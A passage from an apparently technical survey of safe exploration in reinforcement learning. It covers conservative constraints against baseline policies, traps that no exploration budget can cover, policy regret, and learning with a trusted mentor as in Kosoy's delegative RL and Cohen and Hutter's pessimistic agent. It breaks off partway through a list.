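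The cumulative constraint still lets the learner build up slack over many good episodes and then use all of it in one terrible episode. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by requiring that, with high probability, the policy in every episode has a value of at least γ, a threshold somewhat below the baseline's value. The learner may therefore risk a loss of up to κ = V(πb) − γ in each episode, and it can't carry unused slack over to later episodes.

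The StepMix algorithm can switch policies partway through an episode. It first computes an optimistic policy as usual, then builds H + 1 candidates, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Each candidate follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, with h ranging from H (the pure baseline) down to 0 (the pure optimistic policy). The learner computes a lower bound on each candidate's value and picks the candidate with the smallest h among those whose bound is at least γ.

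Suppose episodes have three steps, γ is 2.2, and the lower bounds are as follows:

| Steps on the baseline | Steps on the optimistic policy | Lower bound on value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.4 |

The learner can safely explore in the third step, but if it also explores in the second, the bound falls to 2.0. It uses up the remaining room by randomising the second step. It follows the optimistic policy there with probability ρ and the baseline otherwise, where

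ρ = (2.3 − 2.2)/(2.3 − 2.0) = 1/3.

The lower bound for this mixture is exactly 2.2. As the learner gathers data, the bounds rise, and it explores in earlier and earlier steps until the whole episode follows the optimistic policy. If even the pure baseline's lower bound is below γ, the learner follows the baseline. This can happen at first because the learner isn't told the baseline's value.

Exploring at the end of an episode avoids the problem of changed states. With rewards between 0 and 1, a deviation in the last step can lose at most 1, because the episode restarts before the deviation can affect later rewards. The baseline also never has to take over from an unfamiliar state, because it acts only before the learner deviates.

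Li and colleagues prove that StepMix satisfies the constraint in every episode with high probability. Its regret over K episodes is of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ0(1/κ² + S/κ),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the best possible regret without any constraint, and the rest doesn't grow with K except through logarithms. So a limit on every episode is not much more expensive in the long run than a limit on the total.

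They also say that the added regret matches Yang and colleagues' lower bound for the cumulative constraint "up to a constant", but this overstates the match. StepMix's bound has 1/κ² where the lower bound has 1/(κ(κ + Δ0)), so StepMix's term is larger by a factor of 1 + Δ0/κ. This factor is at most 2 if the baseline is good enough that Δ0 is no larger than κ, but it is 11 when Δ0 = 0.5 and κ = 0.05. The extra S/κ term can widen the difference further.

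The case for a limit on every episode is that an episode is often a natural unit, such as one attempt by a robot to walk across a room. Li and colleagues suggest that under their constraint the robot "does not suffer any damage" while it learns. This claim is too strong, like Moradipari and colleagues' claim about patients, because a policy with a high enough average can still make the robot fall in some episodes.

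A simpler variant, EpsMix, tosses a biased coin before each episode to choose either the optimistic policy or the baseline, then follows that policy throughout. The expected reward averaged over the coin toss is at least γ, but it may be below γ in an episode that follows the optimistic policy. EpsMix has the same regret guarantee as StepMix.

In a random MDP with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, StepMix and EpsMix both reached the best policy in all settings without violating the constraint, and EpsMix reached it slightly sooner. An unconstrained algorithm also reached it but violated the constraint in early episodes. In a second, smaller problem, Li and colleagues added DOPE and OptPess-LP, two algorithms designed for constraints on arbitrary costs. OptPess-LP never left the baseline, while DOPE left it earlier than StepMix but had much higher regret because it explored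 less efficiently.

StepMix can also work without a given baseline policy if it has records of an unknown policy that was good enough. The learner extracts a cautious policy from the records and uses it as the baseline. The theorem requires on the order of H⁵SA/κ̄² recorded episodes, where κ̄ is half the difference between the unknown policy's value and γ. In the experiment, γ was 2.2 and no policy could earn more than 3, so κ̄ was at most 0.4 and the formula gives at least 38,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms. Li and colleagues used 5,000 and 8,000 episodes, and the algorithms still performed almost as well as with a given baseline.

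### Too many states to list

The algorithms so far keep a separate estimate for each state and action, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers MDPs where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d features. It requires the expected total of a second quantity, called utility, to reach a threshold in every episode. A drone, for example, may use a lot of energy for a moment but must not empty its battery. If the utility is the reward itself, this becomes the constraint of Li and colleagues.

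The learner starts with a policy known to be safe by a margin of at least ξ. In each episode it looks for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic utility reaches the threshold. At first there may be no such policy, because the utility estimates are too uncertain, even for the safe policy. Kitamura and colleagues therefore have the learner use the safe policy whenever the uncertainty about that policy's utility exceeds ξ/2. Each use reduces the uncertainty. Once it is low enough, policies that mostly follow the safe one also reach the threshold, and the learner can gradually explore further. In the bandit version, which they analyse first, the learner needs to use the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

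The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states. An earlier algorithm for the same class of problems needed time of order Kᴴ for K episodes of H steps, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of ten steps. It also didn't guarantee safety in every episode.

The regret is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, so its main term grows as the safety margin ξ shrinks. In StepMix, κ affects only an added term, because the best policy for reward satisfies a constraint on reward with room to spare and the learner can eventually stop being cautious. A constraint on a separate quantity may leave the best policy no room, and the learner then has to stay cautious for as long as it learns. Kitamura and colleagues note that nobody knows whether a learner can avoid the factor 1/ξ.

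### Searching over policies directly

Another approach needs no model of the environment. In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) treat each policy as an arm and estimate its value from episodes recorded under other policies. They use importance sampling, which weights each episode by its probability under the new policy relative to its probability under the policies that the learner ran. The environment's transition probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so the learner only needs to know how likely each policy was to choose the recorded actions.

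The COPTIMIST algorithm adds a margin to each estimate when picking an optimistic policy and subtracts it when testing the constraint. In the most favourable case, its regret is of order √K plus a penalty that depends on α and the baseline gap in the same way as in tabular MDPs. An earlier paper, *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2021), adds a conservative constraint to the same kind of search and also allows the constraint to apply only at checkpoints.

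The weakness of importance sampling is that the weights multiply across steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, an episode of ten steps has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a few such episodes dominate the estimate. COPTIMIST caps the weights, and its proof assumes that all the candidate policies produce fairly similar episodes. Daoudi and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't scale to high-dimensional problems.

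On a small grid with a trap, COPTIMIST and conservative UCB-VI both satisfied the constraint at α = 0.1, and conservative UCB-VI had lower regret. COPTIMIST can also handle MountainCar, a standard test with continuous position and speed in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. It never violated the constraint there and did almost as well as the unconstrained version, which violated it for a while.

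But this test was lenient, because a conservative level of 0.5 let the learner give up half of the baseline's reward. Daoudi and colleagues also capped the margin at 20, while the baseline's value was 17, because the margins in the proof made the learner far too cautious. With other caps, the learner still found the best solution but needed more than 5,000 iterations.

The neural-network version keeps the same structure but uses different components. Any standard algorithm can propose a policy. A second network, trained on the recorded data, predicts the policy's value. The learner repeats this on several random samples of the data and lowers the estimate if the predictions disagree widely. The learner runs the policy only if the sum of these lowered estimates satisfies the constraint.

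With this check, a standard deep learning algorithm stayed close to its baseline at first in CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, and then reached the maximum reward. Without the check, the same algorithm fell far below the limit early on. In Hopper and Cheetah, two simulated walking and running tasks, a learner with α = 0.2 was safe "most of the time". Satisfying the constraint throughout required setting a stricter limit than the real one, because the networks overestimated the value of new policies. These results are averages over three runs. Every baseline was a half-trained version of a learning algorithm, and Daoudi and colleagues say these baselines gathered unusually useful data, so a company's existing policy may be less informative.

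All these episodic methods except StepMix choose one policy before each episode and follow it throughout. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) analyses a learner that can switch to a safe prior policy partway through an episode. This is the reverse of StepMix, which runs the baseline first. The original difficulty returns because the safe policy has to take over in a state that the learner's actions led to. The analysis splits the episode's reward at the switch, then uses the learner's uncertainty about the environment to bound the difference between the safe policy's true value from that state and a pessimistic estimate of it.

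## What measuring against the baseline does and does not do about traps

In every algorithm so far, the learner experiments and then hands control back to the baseline. The proofs assume that the baseline can then earn its usual reward again, either immediately or soon after. A trap breaks that assumption. A learner that only copies the baseline is still safe, but it never finds anything better. We can add a baseline to the two-doors example to see what happens to a learner that does more than copy.

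### The waiting room

Put a waiting room in front of the doors. It pays 0.5 per step, and the baseline policy is to stay where it is forever. One door leads to a room that pays 1 per step and the other to a room that pays 0. Neither room has an exit, and nothing in the waiting room indicates which door is which. The step in which the learner opens a door already pays what the room behind it pays. (This is an illustration, not a published result, and the conclusions drawn from it here are arithmetic.)

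At α = 0.1, each step of waiting adds 0.05 to the budget and each worthless step subtracts 0.45. A learner that applied the bandit test would wait nine steps and open a door in the tenth. If the door is the bad one, the learner has earned 4.5 after ten steps, exactly the minimum the constraint requires. In step 11 it returns to the baseline, but staying where it is now earns nothing. Its total is still 4.5 when the constraint requires 4.95, so it has permanently violated the constraint.

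A safe learner has to look ahead to the end of the run. Suppose the run lasts 1,000 steps and the learner opens a door after waiting for n of them. If the door is bad, the learner's total reward stays at 0.5n, while the required minimum rises to 0.9 × 500 = 450 by the last step. The learner needs 0.5n ≥ 450, so it has to wait for at least 900 steps. For a run of T steps, the same calculation gives n ≥ (1 − α)T, whatever the reward per step in the waiting room.

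By then the discovery is worth very little. The learner finishes with 550 if it opens the good door and 450 if it opens the bad one. Staying would give it 500, and the best policy would give it 1,000. Its regret averages 500 over the two possible environments, the same as if it had never opened a door.

With no fixed end, a learner that must satisfy the constraint whichever door is bad can never open a door. After n steps of waiting, its budget is 0.05n, which lasts for n/9 steps in the bad room. Even after waiting a million steps, it would break the constraint after about 111,000 steps in that room. It therefore stays in the waiting room, and its regret against the best policy grows by 0.5 per step.

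Saving up a budget works in a bandit because the learner decides how many times to play a bad arm, so it can limit the loss in advance. In a trap, the learner loses the same amount in every remaining step and can't stop, so with enough steps left the total loss will exceed any budget it has saved.

A guarantee that only has to hold with high probability allows the learner a small risk of falling into a trap. At δ = 0.01, the learner may open a randomly chosen door in 2% of runs, because only half of those, or 1% of all runs, end in the bad room. In the other 98%, it never leaves its starting point.

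### Tossing a coin

The constraint in expectation is much weaker here. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin in step 1 to choose between the left and right doors. Whichever door is good, its expected reward is 0.5 per step, the same as the baseline's. It therefore satisfies the constraint at every step, even at α = 0, without saving anything first, yet it has a 50% chance of spending the rest of the run in the bad room.

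At α = 0.1 the coin doesn't have to be fair. The learner may choose one door with a probability of up to 55%, because it still earns 0.45 per step on average if the other door is the good one.

The conditional constraint of Garcelon and colleagues averages over fresh runs of the policies that the learner has followed. Whether this learner violates it depends on whether the coin toss is part of the policy, even though the learner behaves identically either way. If the learner tosses the coin first and then adopts the policy "go left" or "go right", half of the runs adopt a policy that earns nothing, and those runs violate the constraint. If the learner instead adopts a single policy that goes left with probability 1/2, a fresh run of that policy earns 0.5 per step on average and satisfies the constraint. CUCRL2 explores only with deterministic policies, so it can't satisfy the constraint this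 way, but the definition allows randomised policies.

The coin toss also relies on the learner knowing that one door is good and that the room behind it pays 1. If that room paid 0.8, the coin toss would earn 0.4 on average and violate the constraint at α = 0.1. If there were a third possible environment, C, in which both doors are bad, the coin toss would also be ruled out, because a learner that opens a door in step 1 earns nothing in C.

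The learner may still leave the waiting room, but the probability that it ever does can be at most 0.1. This is the same limit as in the earlier gamble between the baseline and an arm that yields nothing, because in C the learner earns only while it waits. A learner that builds its set of plausible environments from data starts with C in the set, and experience in the waiting room doesn't relax the limit because nothing that happens there is evidence against C.

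### The baseline from the start, or from here

Like regret in an MDP, "what the baseline would have earned" can be defined strictly or leniently. Under the strict definition, the baseline runs from the start. Under the lenient one, it resumes from the learner's current state, and each step counts what the baseline's action would earn there.

Take the learner that waits nine steps and then opens the bad door. After 1,000 steps, the two comparators give very different accounts of it:

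| | Baseline from the start | Baseline resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator's total | 500 | 5 |
| Learner's total | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Regret to the comparator | 495.5 | 0.5 |
| Least the constraint allows | 450 | 4.5 |

The resumed baseline earns 0.5 in each of the first ten steps. After that it is also in the bad room and earns nothing, so the learner's regret relative to it is zero in every later step. The constraint holds forever with this comparator, so the guarantee doesn't protect the learner from the trap.

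Comparison with the resumed baseline also gives the learner almost no credit for finding the good room. Staying there yields a reward of 1 for both the learner and the resumed baseline, so the learner gains on the baseline only in the step when the learner opens the door.

In an ergodic MDP, the comparators differ little if the baseline resumes control and keeps it. However long the run, the baseline's expected total reward from the state where it resumes differs from its expected total from the starting state by at most twice the span of its bias, which is about 1.3 in the shop with rescaled rewards. If the MDP has a trap, the difference can grow without limit as the run gets longer.

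Garcelon and colleagues start the learner and the baseline from the same state, so they use the more demanding comparator. Kosoy points out that some analyses of episodes without a reset are closer to the version where the baseline resumes from the learner's current state, because they take earlier episodes as given.

### Policy regret

The same distinction arises in bandits when an adversary can react to the learner's past actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the standard definition of regret then loses much of its meaning. It compares the learner's losses with those of some fixed action, but assumes the adversary would have reacted as it did to the learner's actual actions. They propose policy regret instead, which is the learner's loss minus the loss it would have suffered if it had played the comparison actions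 from the beginning and the adversary had responded to those.

They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every such adversary. For any learner, let y be an action it chooses in round 1 with some probability p > 0. The adversary assigns every action a loss of 0 in round 1. In all later rounds, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is therefore about pT. Playing any other action from the start would have given a total loss of 0, so the policy regret is also about pT. The standard regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

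This adversary is a trap. With two actions, we can let y be the one the learner is more likely to choose first, so p is at least 1/2 and the policy regret is at least about T/2, as in the original two-door proof. Arora and colleagues don't consider a baseline policy, but their standard regret corresponds to comparing with the resumed baseline, and their policy regret to comparing with the baseline run from the start.

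They also describe how an algorithm can "cheat". Suppose that after a certain action, the adversary always assigns a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action loses 1 per round, but so does every alternative, so its regret stops growing even though it has learned only "how to make its competitors look bad". Similarly, a learner that falls into a trap makes a resumed baseline look bad, because the baseline starts from inside the trap.

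Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the adversary has a limited memory, so that the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues then convert an ordinary bandit algorithm by making it commit to each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary has forgotten everything that came before, and the learner's losses are those it would have had if it had always played that action. Each batch therefore adds at most m to the regret on account of the past. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

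τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches waste fewer rounds on the adversary's memory but leave fewer decisions to learn from. For algorithms with regret of order √T, the best batch length τ gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). For EXP3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, with two actions and a million rounds, the policy regret bound is about 43,000 if the adversary remembers one round and about 235,000 if it remembers ten. EXP3's ordinary regret bound is about 3,100. A trap corresponds to unlimited memory, for which the theorem gives no bound.

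Arora and colleagues compare their limited-memory assumption with a 2008 result by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that a learner can eventually learn any environment that allows it to recover quickly from mistakes. Limited memory serves the same purpose as that recovery condition.

### Strategies that change the environment

Some years earlier, de Farias and Megiddo raised the same objection to regret in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. Their learner chooses among "experts", which are strategies that recommend an action in every round. The environment may respond differently to each expert.

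Their example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With the usual payoffs, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always cooperates earns 3,000, and one that always defects earns 1,004. But standard regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, and defecting is the better reply to any single move, so the defector's regret is zero. The cooperator's is 2,000, because defecting would have earned 5 instead of 3 in every round.

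*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low standard regret. These two players are a counterexample, because the cooperator has zero policy regret relative to always cooperating or always defecting, but its standard regret grows by 2 per round.

De Farias and Megiddo also prove that no learner can always match the best expert, using an example in which the learner gets only one chance. In a coin-matching game, the opponent has a secret string of ten heads and tails. It plays at random for the first ten rounds. If the learner's choices in those rounds match the string, the opponent plays tails forever after, so the learner can win every round. Otherwise, the opponent keeps playing at random. The learner has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the string, and the opponent's random play reveals nothing about it.

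Changing the comparator solves this problem. Suppose the baseline is to choose heads or tails at random, which almost always misses the string and then earns zero on average. A learner that misses the string also earns zero on average, so it does almost as well as the baseline, although it has linear regret against the expert that knew the string. In the waiting room, a learner that stays likewise has no regret for the missed opportunity, but one of the doors still leads to something worse than the baseline.

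De Farias and Megiddo's own remedy is to assume a "flexible" opponent. An expert's average reward must then approach the same limit whatever happened before the learner began to follow it. Their algorithm follows each expert for longer and longer stretches, so that it sees how the environment responds. In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, they relax the assumption by redefining an expert's value. An expert has value μ if, after any possible history, it can secure an expected average of at least μ − c/s^τ over the next s rounds, for some constant c and some given τ > 0. (This τ is unrelated to the batch length above.)

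Multiplying by s shows that the expert may lose at most c·s^(1−τ) in total over those s rounds while recovering from a bad history. If τ is 1, the total loss is at most c however long the expert runs. If τ is 1/2, the total loss may keep growing like √s, but the loss per round still tends to zero.

The algorithm's average reward is then guaranteed to reach at least the value of the best expert in the long run. In the waiting room this guarantee is empty, because every expert's value is zero. The value has to allow for the possible history in which the learner is already in the bad room, where "stay", "go left" and "go right" all earn zero. The original algorithm would probably enter the bad room or the good one very soon, because it starts with a randomly chosen expert, which gives it a 2/3 chance of opening a door in the first step with these three experts.

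De Farias and Megiddo defend the lower standard by arguing that every non-trivial learning algorithm must make fatal mistakes in some environments, so such mistakes aren't necessarily a weakness of the algorithm. This is a fair answer if the aim is to match the best expert. But a learner with a trusted baseline can simply stay with it, which may be trivial as a way of learning but avoids any loss relative to the baseline. De Farias and Megiddo returned to the subject in *Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (2006).

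### The cost of getting back

All of these positive results depend on a limit on how much a past mistake can reduce later reward. Conservative exploration needs such a limit too, and the learner has to know it before its first experiment.

Suppose the baseline earns μ0 per step from the start. Let C be the most that the budget can still shrink after the baseline has taken over again, from any state where an experiment might leave it. An experiment of n steps that may earn nothing is then safe if the budget beforehand is at least

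(1 − α)μ0n + C.

The first term accounts for the experiment, and C accounts for getting back to the baseline's level. This condition follows from the definition of the budget. In a bandit, C is zero because the baseline arm is always available. In the waiting room with an unlimited run, C is infinite.

If the bad room has an exit, the learner can eventually try a door. Suppose the baseline walks from the bad room back to the waiting room in 99 steps without reward. Then C is 99 × 0.45 = 44.55, and opening a door adds another 0.45. The learner needs a budget of 45, so it waits for 900 steps and opens a door on the next. If the door is bad, the learner is back in the waiting room after step 1,000 with exactly the minimum reward. If it knows that one of the doors is good, it can now open the other one and earn 1 per step from then on. Its total regret stays at 550 however long it continues,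 whereas staying in the waiting room has a regret of 500 after 1,000 steps and 500,000 after a million.

If the learner knows only that the walk back is finite, it is in the same position as if there were no exit. After n steps of waiting, the constraint allows it n/9 worthless steps, and the walk might be longer than that. Policy regret differs in this respect. Arora and colleagues' algorithm doesn't require the length m of the adversary's memory as an input, because their bound concerns the total loss and allows early damage. A conservative constraint applies from the first step, so the learner can't measure the loss from recovery by incurring it.

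If the baseline is ergodic, C is finite, because the baseline eventually gets from every state to every other and can lose only a bounded amount per step on the way back. In the notation for average rewards, C is at most the span of the baseline's bias. Ergodicity guarantees only that this span is finite, not that it is small. In the earlier corridor, returning from one end to the other could take 545 million steps.

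Garcelon and colleagues make the bound known by separately assuming that the learner is given the baseline's gain and bias. They justify this by saying that the company already runs the baseline, so it has records. Those records are good evidence about the states the baseline visits, but they give no evidence about states that only an experiment would reach. In the waiting room, a century of records would show a steady 0.5 and a span of zero. In an ergodic MDP, the baseline eventually visits every state, but it may visit some so rarely that no company has any data on them.

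The condition is weaker than ergodicity in one respect, because only the baseline has to be able to recover. The shop isn't ergodic, but its baseline restocks an empty shelf as soon as it takes over, so a learner that assumed every exploratory step earned nothing could explore safely there. But at α = 0.1 it could never explore for more than about a tenth of the time, and its regret would be linear if it had to use the baseline the rest of the time. To do better, it has to count what its exploratory policies earn, and CUCRL2 relies on ergodicity for that too.

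Restarts are a simpler way to get the bound. If the learner returns to the waiting room after every ten steps, the baseline earns 5 per episode, and an episode that earns nothing takes 4.5 from the budget. Nine baseline episodes add that much to it. The learner needs at most two such experiments to find out what is behind both doors, even if both might be bad. It doesn't need to know the way back, because the restart always returns it to the waiting room.

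This requires the restart to restore the environment. Starting a new episode with the next patient restores the average reward of a trial but not the health of the last patient. Kosoy objects more generally that episodic guarantees allow many fatal mistakes during training, which is unacceptable for an expensive spacecraft or in surgery unless a simulation reproduces the real conditions well enough. Kosoy's own regret bound for environments with traps contains a number much like C, which measures how much harm a nonfatal mistake can do, but dealing with fatal mistakes requires outside help.

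### Doors that may be locked

A learner may also be unsure whether a state can be reached, but this is much less harmful than being unsure about a trap.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) studies MDPs whose state space includes states that no policy can reach. Such state spaces are common. In a standard taxi problem, the states are all combinations of the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, and 100 of the 500 combinations can't occur from any permitted start. An optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 assumes that a state it has never visited might give the maximum reward and that some action could lead there. It therefore keeps exploring to try to reach these states, and its regret grows linearly.

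Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL ("truncated UCRL"), temporarily stops trying to reach unseen states. If by step t the learner has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/(SA)) times without reaching an unseen state, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, the algorithm assumes that the action can't lead to one. With ten states and four actions, the threshold is about ten tries at step 4,000 and about 100 at step 400,000. Because the threshold rises, the algorithm keeps retesting this assumption.

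TUCRL's regret is of order √T, and the main term depends on the number of reachable states and the time needed to travel between them, not on the total number of states. In the taxi problem, averaged over 20 runs, UCRL's regret grew linearly while TUCRL learned the task. When Fruit and colleagues removed the unreachable states, the two algorithms performed similarly. Both tests used confidence intervals a hundredth as wide as the theory requires.

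The TUCRL paper's abstract says the algorithm can explore efficiently in "any finite Markov Decision Process", but the theorem requires that the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The waiting room fails this condition because the learner can't come back from the bad room once it enters. TUCRL therefore handles unreachable states but not traps.

A second example from the paper resembles a waiting room with a single door. Waiting gives a reward of 1/2. Pushing the door gives no reward, but the door opens with probability ε, and the room behind it gives a reward of 1. If ε is zero, the door is locked and waiting is optimal. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both keep regret logarithmic when the door is locked and discover reasonably quickly that it opens when it isn't.

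Each push at a locked door adds 1/2 to the regret, so a learner with regret of order ln T can push only about ln T times. A door with ε = 0.01 takes about 100 pushes to open, and ln T reaches 100 only when T is about 10⁴³. A learner that pushes √T times needs only about 10,000 steps, but its regret is of order √T if the door turns out to be locked.

A conservative constraint easily permits this loss, provided that the learner spreads out its pushes. In a million steps, it would push a locked door 1,000 times and lose 500 relative to waiting, while a conservative level of 0.1 permits a loss of 50,000. Each failed push leaves the learner in the waiting room, so it can follow the baseline and start rebuilding its budget in the next step.

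Fruit and colleagues leave open what happens when the learner starts in a state to which it can't return. The answer depends on where the learner can end up. If every policy eventually leads into the same group of connected states, a poor start loses a limited amount of reward, and an efficient algorithm may exist. If different first moves lead to separate groups with different rewards, the two-door proof rules out sublinear regret against the best policy, unless the learner has some other information about the doors.

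## Learning past traps by asking a mentor

The two-door proof works because the learner cannot tell the doors apart. A trusted policy can help it do so. So far the baseline has served as a comparator and a fallback, but the learner can also use a trusted policy as a mentor, an agent it can ask to act on its behalf. Whenever the mentor acts, the learner sees a choice that it has reason to believe is safe. The learner then doesn't have to test a door itself and risk a loss that continues forever, which no budget can cover.

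### One opened door

Suppose the waiting room still pays 0.5 per step, and the bad room still pays nothing and has no exit. The good door now gives a reward of 1 and returns the learner to the waiting room for the next step, so the learner can use what it finds out more than once. In each step, the mentor opens the good door with probability 0.1 and otherwise waits. The learner knows this about the mentor, but doesn't know which door is good. (Like the original waiting room, this is an illustration and not a published result.)

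The learner lets the mentor act until a door opens. While the mentor waits, the learner finds out nothing about which door is good, because the mentor would wait just as often if the doors were swapped. Once the mentor opens a door, the learner knows that door is good and opens it itself in every later step.

This takes ten queries on average, and in nine of them the mentor waits. Each wait earns 0.5 less than opening the good door, so the expected regret against the best policy is 4.5. Over 1,000 steps the best policy earns 1,000, the learner about 995.5 and the mentor 550. The expected regret stays at 4.5 however long the run lasts, and the learner never risks the bad room.

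All of this depends on the mentor never opening the bad door and sometimes opening the good one. A baseline that stays in the waiting room forever is equally safe but useless as a mentor, because watching it reveals nothing about the doors.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning turns this idea into a general algorithm with a regret bound. The learner can delegate a step by letting the mentor, whom the paper calls an advisor, choose the action. The learner then sees that choice and the next state.

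The learner starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes a complete MDP with finitely many states and actions, and also how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The rewards are the same under all of them. Under every hypothesis, the mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the average reward per step still achievable in the long run. Entering a trap does this, but wasting a step doesn't.
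- It takes some action that is optimal for long-term planning with a probability greater than ε, a number fixed in advance.

Kosoy calls such a mentor "ε-sane". The mentor in the door example is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. The learner divides time into intervals and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns to them. This is called posterior sampling.
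2. In each step, it finds the action that is best in the long run under the drawn hypothesis.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the mentor would never take the action in this state under one of them, the learner delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
4. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
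5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the learner discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, then for the rest of that interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates to the mentor when no action passes.

As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the check in step 3 allows only actions that the real mentor sometimes takes. The real mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, so the check keeps the learner out of traps.

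The check also limits how often the learner has to delegate. The learner usually delegates because its hypotheses disagree about whether the mentor would ever take the proposed action. Under one hypothesis the mentor takes it with probability above ε, and under another it never does, so the mentor's choice is evidence about which hypothesis is true. The learner's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N. Each delegation reduces this entropy by at least order ηε on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

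We can do this calculation exactly for the two doors. The initial uncertainty is ln 2. A delegation removes all of it with probability 0.1 and none otherwise, so it removes 0.1 × ln 2 on average. Dividing ln 2 by this gives ten delegations, as before.

Regret is measured against the best policy for the true environment, run from the same starting state. Kosoy discounts a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, so T = 1/(1 − γ) serves as the length of the run. With η of order T^(−1/4) and intervals of order T^(1/4) steps, the regret is of order T^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4) with high probability. If T is multiplied by 16, the regret bound grows by a factor of eight and the number of delegations doubles.

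So the learner has sublinear regret against the best policy in an environment with traps, which no learner could guarantee without a mentor or some other information. Always delegating to the mentor would not guarantee this. As Kosoy points out, a mentor who picks arms at random in a bandit is ε-sane, because a bandit has no traps and the mentor sometimes picks the best arm. A learner that always delegated to this mentor would have linear regret.

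The bound is informative only for very long horizons, because it grows with N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, three actions and ε = 0.1, it falls below the trivial limit of T only when T exceeds about 30 million steps. That figure leaves out an unspecified constant and any loss from mistakes short of a trap.

### Objections to the guarantee

One limitation is that the algorithm does not guarantee sublinear regret if a single version of it runs forever. Kosoy calls it "not anytime" because η and the length of the intervals depend on the horizon. Each time the learner discards an unlikely hypothesis, it risks discarding the true one. The chance that this ever happens is at most η(N − 1), which is 9% for ten hypotheses and η = 0.01. A learner that has discarded the true hypothesis may enter a trap and lose reward at every later step, so with a fixed η its expected regret can grow linearly.

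The theorem therefore covers a family of learners, one for each horizon. Those built for longer horizons use a smaller η and lose less per step on average. This guarantee is weaker than one that a single learner has low regret at all times. It suits a user who knows in advance how many steps matter.

The word "never" in the first condition on the mentor is also very strict. A soft-maximising mentor takes every action with some probability, but takes better actions more often. If it opens the bad door once in 10,000 queries, a learner that keeps asking will eventually end up in the bad room. A learner built for a fixed horizon asks a limited number of times, and over 100 queries the risk is only about 1%. But the algorithm can't simply accept that risk, because its safety check passes any action the mentor might ever take, and a soft-maximising mentor might take any action. The learner would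 therefore never delegate, and would open whichever door its drawn hypothesis favoured.

An earlier version of the result appeared on the AI Alignment Forum as *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017). It weakened a still earlier assumption that the optimal action must be the mentor's most likely choice. In the setting with the stronger assumption, only the mentor could see the rewards, and regret was of order T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for the merely sane mentor. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, this is 10,000 compared with about 32,000.

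The post also allows for "corrupt" states, in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable. The mentor must then be sane in all other states and never lead the learner into a corrupt one, and there must always be a sufficiently good action that avoids corrupt states. Kosoy concedes that even these conditions are unrealistic for human mentors, because they assume that the mentors can already avoid every catastrophe.

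Michael Cohen objected in a comment on Kosoy's post that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, because a line in a proof assumes that the learner can reach every state from the starting state. If this meant that the environment had no traps, the theorem would be no advance on ordinary reinforcement learning.

The objection mixes up two kinds of reachability. The door example satisfies the assumption because the learner can reach the bad room from the waiting room, but it isn't ergodic because the learner can't return. Leaving out states the learner can never reach doesn't remove any trap it could fall into. The line also comes from the part of the proof about corrupt states, and the main theorem doesn't need it. Cohen's own later work with Marcus Hutter describes Kosoy's 2019 result as a regret bound for a non-ergodic MDP.

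### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the strong assumption of a finite list of MDPs and allows environments in which the next observation and reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent needs only a countable set of world-models that includes the true one, such as the set of roughly every environment that a computer could simulate. It also needs a countable set of mentor-models that includes the real mentor, who does not have to act sensibly.

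In each step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%.
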